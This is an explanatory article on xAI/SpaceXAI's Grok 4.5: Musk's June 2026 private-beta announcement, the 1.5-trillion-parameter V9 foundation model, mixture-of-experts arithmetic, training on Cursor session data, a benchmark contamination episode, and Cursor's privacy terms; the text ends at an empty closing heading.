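# Grok 4.5: the June 2026 private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, and the model behind it

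## What Musk announced on 28 June 2026

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a type of AI program that reads and writes text and computer code. It is used mainly for programming and office work, and belongs to the Grok family, which Elon Musk's company xAI began in November 2023 with a chatbot. On Sunday 28 June 2026, ten days before the public could use the model, Musk announced on his social network X that Grok 4.5 "is now in private beta at SpaceX & Tesla". A private beta is a trial of unreleased software by a chosen group of users. Musk runs both SpaceX, a rocket maker that by then owned xAI, and Tesla, a car maker.

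*Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), an IANS report published by Prokerala, quoted the post the same day. Musk wrote that the model came from "our 1.5T V9 foundation model", a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion adjustable numbers, "with Cursor data added in supplemental training". Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, from a company that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. Musk also wrote, "Early evals show performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus". Evals are tests, and Opus is a line of large models from the rival developer Anthropic. He added that reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, was still improving the model, and that the Grok Build coding harness, the software through which the model works on a programmer's files, was also getting better. He said that new models, "completely trained from scratch", would follow every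 month for the rest of the year.

Outsiders could check almost none of this on the day. Musk named no test and gave no score, and "close to, perhaps exceeding" would be wrong only if the model were far behind Opus. He also didn't say which version of Opus he meant, which affects the comparison. In July the developer, under its new name SpaceXAI, published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which covers the model's training, abilities and safety tests. The card reports that Opus 4.8 solved 55.8% of the tasks in one programming test and Opus 4.7 solved 40.1%. A model scoring halfway between them would beat Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.8.

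Musk also did not say how many people at SpaceX and Tesla had access, which could have been a few dozen engineers or many thousands of employees. He gave no release date, though earlier updates had pointed to mid-June. Training was still under way, so his "early evals" were of an unfinished version. Unless SpaceXAI notes otherwise, the results in the model card are for the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that customers use, so they do not show what results Musk had in June.

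### How developers make such a model

Most of the terms in the post refer to stages in building a language model. A language model is built around a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. V9 has 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as v8-small, the model behind Grok on X at the time. The network takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often parts of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Developers measure their training data in tokens and bill their customers by the token.

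In pretraining, the first stage, the developers start with random parameters and run the network over a vast collection of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

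Pretraining produces a foundation model, which has learned grammar, facts and programming languages because they help it predict text, but has had little or no training in following users' instructions. SpaceXAI lists the data for Grok 4.5 as publicly available data, data the company generated itself and other data it had secured the rights to. The pretraining data end in January 2026.

The next stage is what Musk called supplemental training. Developers typically keep training the model to predict the next token, but on a narrower selection of data from areas where they want it to be strong. SpaceXAI lists "targeted midtraining" at this point in the model card, and in a footnote it confirms supplemental training on anonymised data from users' work in the Cursor editor, to improve coding and agentic performance. Cursor's release note, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, gives the same sequence: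 a newly pretrained model, then trillions of tokens of Cursor data, then reinforcement learning. Both companies are describing their own product, but nobody else is in a position to know how it was trained, and their accounts agree with what Musk wrote before the release.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the foundation model behave more like an assistant. The developers pair requests with good responses and train the model to produce those responses. Without this step, a model may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its pretraining text.

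In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, often many times, and no longer learns from responses that the developers supply. A person or software scores each attempt, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Programming suits this method well because software can automatically check whether the model's change to the code works. SpaceXAI writes of "human and synthetic reward signals", meaning scores from people and scores from software. On 28 June, Musk said RL was still improving Grok 4.5, so the trial at SpaceX and Tesla ran alongside the last part of training.

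A model "trained from scratch" goes through the whole training sequence, starting from random parameters. Developers can also make a new version by training an existing model further, which usually takes far less computing. Either kind may get a new version number, so customers cannot tell from the number how the model was made.

Developers track progress and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The programming test on which the two versions of Opus differed so much is a benchmark called DeepSWE. Each of its tasks is a problem in existing code. The model must read the code, edit files, run commands and submit a change, which automatic checks accept or reject. The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves on its first attempt.

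A language model cannot do any of this alone, because it only outputs text. It needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. People in the industry call a model working in such a loop an agent.

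Grok Build is xAI's command-line harness for programmers. IANS described it as an internal system, but xAI had opened it to paying subscribers on 25 May, according to the list of announcements accompanying SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026).

Any score on a task of this kind therefore reflects both the model and the harness. SpaceXAI reports two sets of DeepSWE results in its model card. In one, each developer's model ran in that developer's own harness. In the other, which used an updated version of the test, every model ran in the same small harness. Grok 4.5 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in one set and behind it in the other. The change of test may account for part of that difference, but it still matters that Musk did not say how his early tests were run. His two remarks about RL and the harness are also connected, since a developer can train a model in the same harness that customers will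 use. Cursor had trained its earlier model Composer 2.5 this way, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

Before releasing a model to outside customers, developers often let a limited group use it for real work, because people bring it problems that no benchmark contains. On release, customers get access through the developer's own products or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

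### Why an xAI model was a SpaceX product

Press reports of 28 June called the developer xAI. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and in March 2025 it took over X, the social network on which he posted the announcement. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with shares and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. In May Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* called the listing the biggest initial public offering on record.

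By the end of June, "xAI" was a name for part of SpaceX, and Musk said in the post that the coming monthly models would appear through SpaceX. This affects how much weight his claims can carry, because he was chief executive of a company that had been on the stock market for sixteen days and was about to sell the product he was describing. SpaceX, one of the two companies testing the model, owned its developer. The other, Tesla, is a separate listed company, but Musk is also its chief executive.

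The unit took the name SpaceXAI in July, around the time of the release, and Moon (2026) used the new name in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. At first it was only a trade name. According to a footnote in the model card, XAI LLC was doing business as SpaceXAI. By 12 August the legal name had changed too, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists the provider as SpaceXAI LLC.

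In October, after President Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, Musk agreed to rename the unit again, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The company has since put the new name into some of its older announcements, including a July entry on its website that now describes Grok 4.5 as "SpaceXSI's smartest model".

### From V9 to Grok 4.7

The public got access to Grok 4.5 on Wednesday 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* reported that customers could use it that day in Grok Build, on all Cursor plans and through SpaceXAI's developer console, though not yet in the European Union. Peers also dated the launch to that Wednesday in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

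Some sources give other launch dates. Early on 8 July, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) still reported that Musk had promised the model for Thursday 9 July, and the company's own list of announcements dates the launch to 16 July. People who use Grok on its website, in its phone apps or on X did not get the model until 22 July. SpaceXAI published the model card, which sets out its safety tests, on 14 July, six days after customers began using the model, and released a revised version on 20 July.

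SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and described it in the European disclosure as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Cursor, which trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, wrote that it uses a new, larger base model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
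| Late May | Musk says that V9 has finished training | 1.5 trillion parameters |
| 28 June | Musk announces the private beta of Grok 4.5 | At SpaceX and Tesla |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5 | Grok Build, Cursor and the developers' console first |
| 14 July | SpaceXAI publishes the model card | Revised version on 20 July |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 | Further training of Grok 4.5 |
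| 21 September | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.7 | New, larger base model |

In late November 2026, Grok 4.7 was still the newest language model in the family. The company had since released other kinds of products, including the speech model Grok Voice 3.0 on 14 October.

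## The V9 foundation model and its 1.5 trillion parameters

xAI finished training V9, the foundation model under Grok 4.5, in May 2026. Musk, who first called it V9-Medium, described it that month by comparing it with v8-small, a model of about 0.5 trillion parameters that customers were then using under the name Grok 4.2. Musk found serious faults in v8-small's training data, according to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, a report by a Chinese AI news outlet: the quality was low, the coverage had gaps and the proportions of different material were wrong. xAI had also optimised V9 for Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia processors than the Hopper generation on which v8-small ran. Coinlive adds that xAI had improved its training methods, and that the good early results Musk mentioned came before the model had seen any Cursor data.

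xAI therefore changed the size, the data, the methods and the processors all at once. It has published no experiment that separates their effects, so the threefold increase in parameters can't take the credit for everything V9 does better.

### The evidence for the figure

Nobody outside SpaceXAI can count V9's parameters, because the company sells access to Grok 4.5 without publishing them. For months, the 1.5 trillion figure came from Musk's posts. The release announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (SpaceXAI, 2026), omits it, as does the model card's account of training.

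The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives conflicting accounts of the model's size. Its launch-day article, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), gives 1.5 trillion parameters and credits Musk with disclosing the figure, but its reference page, *Grok 4.5*, states that SpaceXAI has not disclosed the size. The reference page is out of date, because SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, published on 12 August, places that model in a "1.5T-scale model family" and describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5. "Scale" leaves room for rounding, so the exact total could be somewhat higher or lower.

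Some websites also put a 1-trillion-parameter Grok 4.4 between the two models. AskFuzz's *Musk unveils Grok 4.5 beta at SpaceX* (2026) describes Grok 4.4 as shipping at that size and V9 as 50% larger. This seems to come from a plan Musk laid out in April. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* reported the schedule as Grok 4.3 at 0.5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.4 at 1 trillion in early May, and Grok 4.5 at 1.5 trillion three weeks later. MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) repeated the plan on 1 May, and in August its editors added a warning not to treat the article as a current status report.

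There is no sign that xAI released Grok 4.4. In its model card, SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis describes Grok 4.5 as three times the size of its predecessor, which fits a predecessor with 0.5 trillion parameters, not 1 trillion.

### Training data and processors

SpaceXAI's July description of its data corresponds fairly closely to Musk's complaints about v8-small. The company lists three measures. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document, which would otherwise count many times in training and which models tend to memorise. Quality scoring uses a program to rate each document so that the developers can drop or thin out the poor ones. Domain-focused selection sets how much of the mixture comes from areas such as code or science. SpaceXAI doesn't say how much material it removed or how much the filtering helped.

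In its European disclosure, SpaceXAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form, so the true number could be 11 trillion or 50 trillion. The company also reported more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, although Grok 4.5 produces only text. It entered "Not applicable" in the field for other models that the new one depends on, which supports the claim that it trained V9 from scratch.

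The disclosure covers data collected as late as June 2026, while the model card lists January 2026 as the pretraining data cutoff. Both can be right, because the disclosure covers every stage of training. V9 was complete in May, so any data collected in June can only have gone into the later stages.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia says its GB300 systems train models more than four times as fast as Hopper hardware.

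In May, Cursor identified the site as Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. ITPUB reported that the site had 550,000 Blackwell processors and that xAI was training seven models on them at once. If that is right, Grok 4.5 used only a modest part of the site. Axios noted that SpaceXAI was leasing the same computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and that it might have to choose between this income and its own models as its computing needs grew.

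### The model that Cursor announced in June

At a conference in June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the company was training a model from scratch for the first time. The model had roughly 1.5 trillion parameters and had been pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition*. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the model took ten to twenty times as much computing as earlier Cursor models, and that Cursor intended it for more than coding and expected to release it within weeks. Neither report connected the model with Grok 4.5.

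The larger model that Cursor announced in May was almost certainly Grok 4.5. Cursor wrote then, in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. In July, in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, it described Grok 4.5 as trained jointly with SpaceXAI and as its first model built for more than software engineering. The size, partner, purpose and timing all match, and the two companies released no other newly pretrained model that summer.

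Truell said in June that training was under way, although Musk had declared V9 finished in May. Musk was probably referring only to the foundation model, and Truell to the stages after pretraining as well.

The processor counts also differ, with more than 100,000 in the June report and tens of thousands in SpaceXAI's announcement. Cursor may have been counting in H100 equivalents, as it did in May when it credited Colossus 2 with a million of them. At Nvidia's ratio of four Hopper processors, such as the H100, to one GB300, 25,000 GB300s would do the work of 100,000 H100s. This is a guess, and a reporting error would explain the gap equally well. SpaceXAI's figure is safer to use because it comes directly from the company that ran the processors.

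Truell also compared the model's size with that of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, putting both of those below 2 trillion parameters. Machine Heart noted that some observers asked for evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts, and outside estimates vary widely. One estimate, based on how many obscure facts a model can recall, put GPT-5.5 at nearly 10 trillion, though critics dispute the method.

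### Mixture of experts

Cursor describes Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer ordinarily has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into each token. The feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part, in most or all layers, with a set of smaller networks called experts and a router that chooses among them.

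When a token reaches such a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, x. The router holds a list of the same length, wᵢ, for each expert i. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, which gives that expert's score:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x

The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts

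Only the chosen experts run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run for this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and routing happens separately in each layer.

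The router is trained along with the rest of the model. It tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty or a correction that distributes them more evenly. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

Developers vary this recipe, for example by scoring the experts differently or by adding one that runs for every token. SpaceXAI has not published V9's number of experts or its value of k. It was more open about its first model, Grok-1, which had 314 billion parameters and eight experts, two of which ran for each token, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. If all the parameters had been in the experts, a quarter of them, or 78.5 billion, would have been used for each token. The true number is a little higher because every token also uses the attention parameters.

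A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes: its total number of parameters, and the number of active parameters, those that take part in processing one token. Musk's 1.5 trillion is the total. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor has published an active count for V9. Digital Applied (2026) collected both figures for several models whose developers do publish them:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
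|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| V9 | 1.5 trillion | Not published | Unknown |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is closest to V9 in total size. If V9 activated the same share of its parameters, it would use about 46 billion per token, and with Qwen's share it would use about 140 billion. This threefold range matters because a model's running cost depends more on its active parameters than on its total.

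### How much memory V9 needs

The memory the model takes up still depends on its total parameter count. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so the operator normally keeps all of them in the processors' fast memory.

Developers choose how precisely to store each parameter. At one byte each, 1.5 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes. Half a byte, or four bits, reduces that to 0.75 terabytes, but four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, and the rounding may reduce accuracy. One GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so V9 would need at least six GPUs at one byte per parameter (1,500 ÷ 288 = 5.2) and at least three at half a byte (750 ÷ 288 = 2.6). Unlike Hopper processors, Blackwell processors can calculate directly with four-bit numbers, which may be part of what Musk meant by optimising V9 for Blackwell. SpaceXAI has not said which precision it uses.

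The operator needs more than this minimum because the processors must also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and Grok 4.5 accepts up to 500,000 tokens at a time. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 connected GPUs with about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory in total. One rack could hold V9 and still have most of its memory free for conversations.

Training takes far more memory because the software stores each parameter along with its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A common arrangement needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For V9, that would be 24 terabytes, more than a rack can hold, and intermediate results would add to that.

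Developers therefore divide the model among many processors. Cursor described doing this for Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because the experts held most of the parameters, Cursor spread them over a wide group of GPUs. It kept the rest of the network within smaller groups to reduce traffic between machines. Cursor hasn't said whether it and SpaceXAI divided V9 the same way.

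### How much computing the training took

A standard rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as many, or four more.

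SpaceXAI has published neither N nor D, so any figure for V9 is only an illustration. Assume 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. With 46 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the lowest token count that the European disclosure allows, C falls to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. If every token passed through all 1.5 trillion parameters, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, fifteen times as many as in the first example. Avoiding this extra computation is the main reason for using a mixture of experts.

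If each GPU performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 50,000 GPUs would complete 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about four days. A pretraining run of several weeks on that many GPUs would mean that V9 had more active parameters or was trained on more tokens than the example assumes.

The formula also excludes reinforcement learning and the experiments and failed runs during development. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* similarly distinguishes the final training run from the total computing used to develop a model.

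Cursor's statements don't narrow the range much. In May it wrote that the new model would use ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. It did not publish a figure for Composer 2.5 or say whether the comparison included the compute Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5.

### What size says about ability

Parameter counts attract attention because larger models do predict text better when everything else stays equal. Researchers at Google DeepMind (then called DeepMind) put this into a formula in 2022:

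L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from hundreds of training runs. They estimated α at 0.34, so tripling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about 31%. It leaves the other two terms unchanged, so more parameters can't make up for too little data. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same amount of computing, it beat their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

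The formula describes models that use every parameter on every token, so it applies only loosely to a mixture of experts. It also predicts loss, which has a much less regular relation to success at tasks such as fixing a program. Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, because at that point OpenAI gained more from the later stages of training than from a larger pretraining run. GPT-5 still surpassed GPT-4.5 on most tests of reasoning and programming.

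xAI's own models are a good example of how little size alone reveals. In November 2025, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts those two models at 3 trillion, twice the size of V9, yet SpaceXAI called Grok 4.5 its strongest model ever. Further training of a model can also bring large gains without adding parameters: Grok 4.6, from the same 1.5-trillion-parameter family, solved 65.9% of the tasks in the updated DeepSWE test, compared with 54.0% for Grok 4.5.

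Size is a better guide to a model's factual knowledge. Among open mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts it much better than active parameter count does, presumably because a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens don't use. V9 fits this pattern. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, though V9's newer and cleaner data may account for part of that gain.

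Grok 4.5 also guessed more often. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 54% of the time, compared with 25% for Grok 4.3. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16% of all questions to about 26%, even though Grok 4.5 also answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis describes this as common in larger models, which tend to be more confident in their knowledge.

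## Training on data from Cursor

In the Cursor editor, a developer can write code by hand or describe a change and have an AI agent make it. The developer chooses the agent's language model, which can come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Cursor itself. Anysphere, which makes the editor, launched its AI programming assistant in 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 30 November 2026, Cursor was renamed Grok Build, and the older command-line tool of that name became its companion. When Grok 4.5 came out, the editor and the command-line tool were separate products from separate companies.

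Cursor calls its own models Composer. It built Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training took 85% of the computing, according to traeai's *Cursor's New Model*, a machine-written summary of a Chinese article. Cursor therefore already knew how to turn somebody else's general model into a programming model. It also had years of records of developers at work. xAI must have had few of its own, because Grok Build was so new.

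### From a coding session to a training example

When an agent works on a task, the editor can log the developer's request, the files the agent opened, its edits and commands, the error messages, the developer's corrections, and whether the developer kept the change.

In a hypothetical session, a developer who maintains a small hotel's booking software types, "The March income report leaves out 31 March." The agent searches the code and finds that the report calls a function, list_days, for 1 March to 31 March. The function stops one day before the end date, so the agent changes it to include that date and runs the project's automatic tests.

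One test fails because the program now bills a guest who arrives on 1 March and leaves on 3 March for three nights instead of two. The agent opens the billing code, sees that it uses the same function, and undoes the edit. It then changes the end date in the report to 1 April, and every test passes. The developer replaces "1 April" with "the first day of the next month", so that the report works all year, and keeps the change.

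Anyone who reads the finished code sees one changed line. The log contains much more:

| Part of the session | Visible in the finished code? | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | No | How people describe a fault before they know its cause |
| The first edit and the failed test | No | Other parts of a program may depend on a shared function |
| The search through the billing code | No | Where to look after an unexpected error |
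| The undone edit | No | When to abandon a repair |
| The developer's correction | Only the result | A fix for one month should work for every month |

Cursor and SpaceXAI have not published the format of their training examples. AI companies commonly use software to discard the sessions they are not allowed to use and to remove names, passwords and similar details from the rest. They then join the entries of each session, in order, into one long text, with markers that separate the developer's words, the agent's actions and the tools' output. They train the model to predict the next token in this text, as in pretraining.

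The developers can choose which tokens count towards the loss:

L = −(Σₜ mₜ ln pₜ) / Σₜ mₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts and 0 otherwise. In the hotel session, the developers might set mₜ to 0 for the agent's mistaken first edit. The model would still read the mistake while learning to predict the recovery, but it would not be trained to repeat it.

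Suppose that, just after the failed test, the model assigns a 5% probability to the token that begins the command to open the billing code. The loss on that token is 3.00. If training on many similar sessions raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69, and the model becomes much more likely to investigate the error this way. The model can't learn this from finished code, which contains no record of the failed test. Public discussions of bugs and the saved histories of open-source projects contain some failed attempts, but people usually leave out most of the commands and error messages in between.

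Whether the developer kept the change helps to sort good sessions from bad ones, but it isn't a reliable grade. Developers sometimes keep faulty code they haven't read closely, and they may reject good code because they have changed their minds. Training on logs also teaches a model to imitate the agents in them, including their bad habits.

### What the companies have disclosed

Cursor says it contributed trillions of tokens that capture how users interact with code and software tools. The data include both existing software and exchanges between developers and agents, but Cursor has not published the proportions.

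If sessions averaged 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would correspond to ten million sessions. The number of different sessions could be much smaller, because agents often reread the same files and developers can train on the same data more than once. SpaceXAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for all stages of training. Both figures are open-ended, so the Cursor data could be a small or large share of the total.

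Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to specialize in programming but deliberately used a broader mix of training data for Grok 4.5, adding science and mathematics tasks, research papers and other material from office and research work. A broad mix is a common precaution, because a model trained on a narrow selection for long enough can lose some of its other abilities. The broad mix also makes it harder to tell how much the coding sessions contributed.

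The model card presents Grok 4.5 as the first of a family of models from SpaceXAI and Cursor. Its footnote on the "anonymized Cursor workflow data" does not explain how either company anonymised the data. Account names and email addresses are fairly easy to remove, but code can also contain a company's name in a comment, the address of an internal server or a method that only one firm uses. It is unknown how much of this remained in the training data.

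### Whether the data made the model better

Musk reported good early results for V9 in late May, before the Cursor data was added, as Coinlive noted. He gave no scores then or on 28 June, after supplemental training had added the data, so the improvement between the two dates cannot be calculated. Even with scores, some of the improvement would be due to reinforcement learning rather than the Cursor data.

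Researchers would normally answer the question with an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. SpaceXAI would train one copy of V9 on the Cursor data and an identical copy on the same number of tokens of ordinary code, because extra training of any kind may help. Both copies would go through the same reinforcement learning and attempt the same tasks in the same harness. The difference between their scores would be the effect of the Cursor data. A third copy, trained only on the finished code from the Cursor sessions, would show whether the errors and corrections add anything.

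The test would need many tasks. With 500 tasks, of which each copy solves about half, the standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

and the standard error of the difference, if the two results are independent, is about 3.2 points. Only a gain of more than about 6 points would then stand out clearly from chance. Repeated runs would allow SpaceXAI to detect a smaller effect, and it could save money by doing the experiment on a smaller model first.

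Neither company published such a comparison with the release. Cursor's announcement doesn't include one, and SpaceXAI compares finished models in the model card's coding tests. Composer 2.5 provides some indirect evidence, because anyone can compare it with Kimi K2.5, which lacks Cursor's training. But Cursor also used reinforcement learning and large amounts of synthetic data on Composer 2.5, so that comparison would not isolate the effect of the users' sessions. The sessions plausibly helped Grok 4.5, given what they contain, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

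### The CursorBench contamination

Cursor left Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench, the company's own coding benchmark, out of its announcement because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. In a footnote, Cursor wrote that this gave the model an advantage on the benchmark and that "the exact impact is unclear".

This is contamination, which occurs when training data contain a benchmark's answers or other material that makes its tasks easier. CursorBench's tasks presumably involve Cursor's own code, since the snapshot would not have helped otherwise. A model trained on that code might already have seen finished solutions. Even if the snapshot predated the solutions, the model could still have learned where to find a function and what the surrounding code does, while its competitors would have to search.

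Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model would normally solve half of them. If familiarity from the training data raises its success rate to 90% on 20 of the tasks, its total rises from 50 to 58 (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.9). To correct the score, Cursor would need to know which tasks benefited and how the model would have done on them otherwise. It could find out by training another copy without the snapshot, which would be expensive, or by writing tasks about code the model has not seen.

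Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of CursorBench. Grok 4.6 would still have been affected, since SpaceXAI produced it by training Grok 4.5 further. Grok 4.7 had a better chance of avoiding the problem because it had a new base model.

Cursor was right to leave the score out and deserves some credit for explaining why. The risk goes beyond this accident, because many public benchmarks take their tasks from open-source projects. Some Cursor users work on those projects, and their sessions could contain solutions to the tasks. Cursor does not report checking for this in its announcement.

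### How SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership on 21 April 2026. SpaceX would help Cursor train programming models and received an option to buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year. If it didn't buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). The option price was not far above the valuation of more than $50 billion at which Cursor had reportedly been in talks to raise $2 billion from investors.

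SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, four days after its stock market listing, and agreed to pay the $60 billion entirely in its own shares. Musk announced the private beta twelve days later. Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX* reported that the deal closed on 14 August. That was more than five weeks after the release of Grok 4.5. The companies had therefore done all the training for the release while Cursor was still legally independent, which affects how Cursor's privacy terms apply.

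### Whose sessions Cursor could use

Cursor's users control the use of their data mainly through a setting called Privacy Mode. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, in the version that applied from 9 June, Cursor promised not to train on customers' data while the setting was on. Its agreements also barred the providers of other models from storing the data or training on it. However, if an automatic check flagged a conversation for suspected abuse, the provider could store it for investigation.

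With Privacy Mode off, Cursor could store code, prompts and editor actions, the kinds of data in the hotel example, and use them to "train our models". The Cursor data used to train Grok 4.5 should therefore have come from people who had the setting off, if Cursor followed its terms. Cursor states on its help page *Privacy and data* that the setting works the same way for Grok 4.5 as for every other model. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off. As a result, the data probably contain relatively little code from large companies and more from individuals and small projects.

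ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in Cursor's privacy policy under which Cursor does not train on users' inputs or the AI's suggestions unless users have "explicitly agreed". The clause has exceptions for material that users report to Cursor and for security reviews. Whether leaving Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement depends on how Cursor presented the choice to each user.

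It is less clear whether "our models" includes Grok 4.5. Cursor says it trained the model jointly, so it can reasonably call the model its own. But SpaceXAI also owns and sells it, and xAI was a separate company at the time of the training. In its entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor promised that data collected with Privacy Mode off would never be used for "third-party training". A user who read that entry would hardly have expected the data to help train Grok. The June terms mentioned neither SpaceX nor a jointly trained model. Cursor could argue that it handled the data itself and never gave it to xAI, but neither company's release documents describe the arrangement.

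Cursor changed its terms twice around the time of the release. According to ConductAtlas, the June revision removed a blanket statement that neither Cursor nor third parties would ever train on users' code, and added the exception for suspected abuse. It kept the promise not to train when Privacy Mode is on, but worded it more specifically.

The next version is dated 15 July, a week after the release. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that Cursor added SpaceXAI to the model providers whose data policies users should read. Cursor also deleted the sentence about sharing prompts with providers whose models a user selects, and a footnote that exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. ConductAtlas rates the change as minor and considers it mostly a clarification, but deleting the footnote removed an express promise to owners of older accounts.

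### Criticism and Cursor's reply

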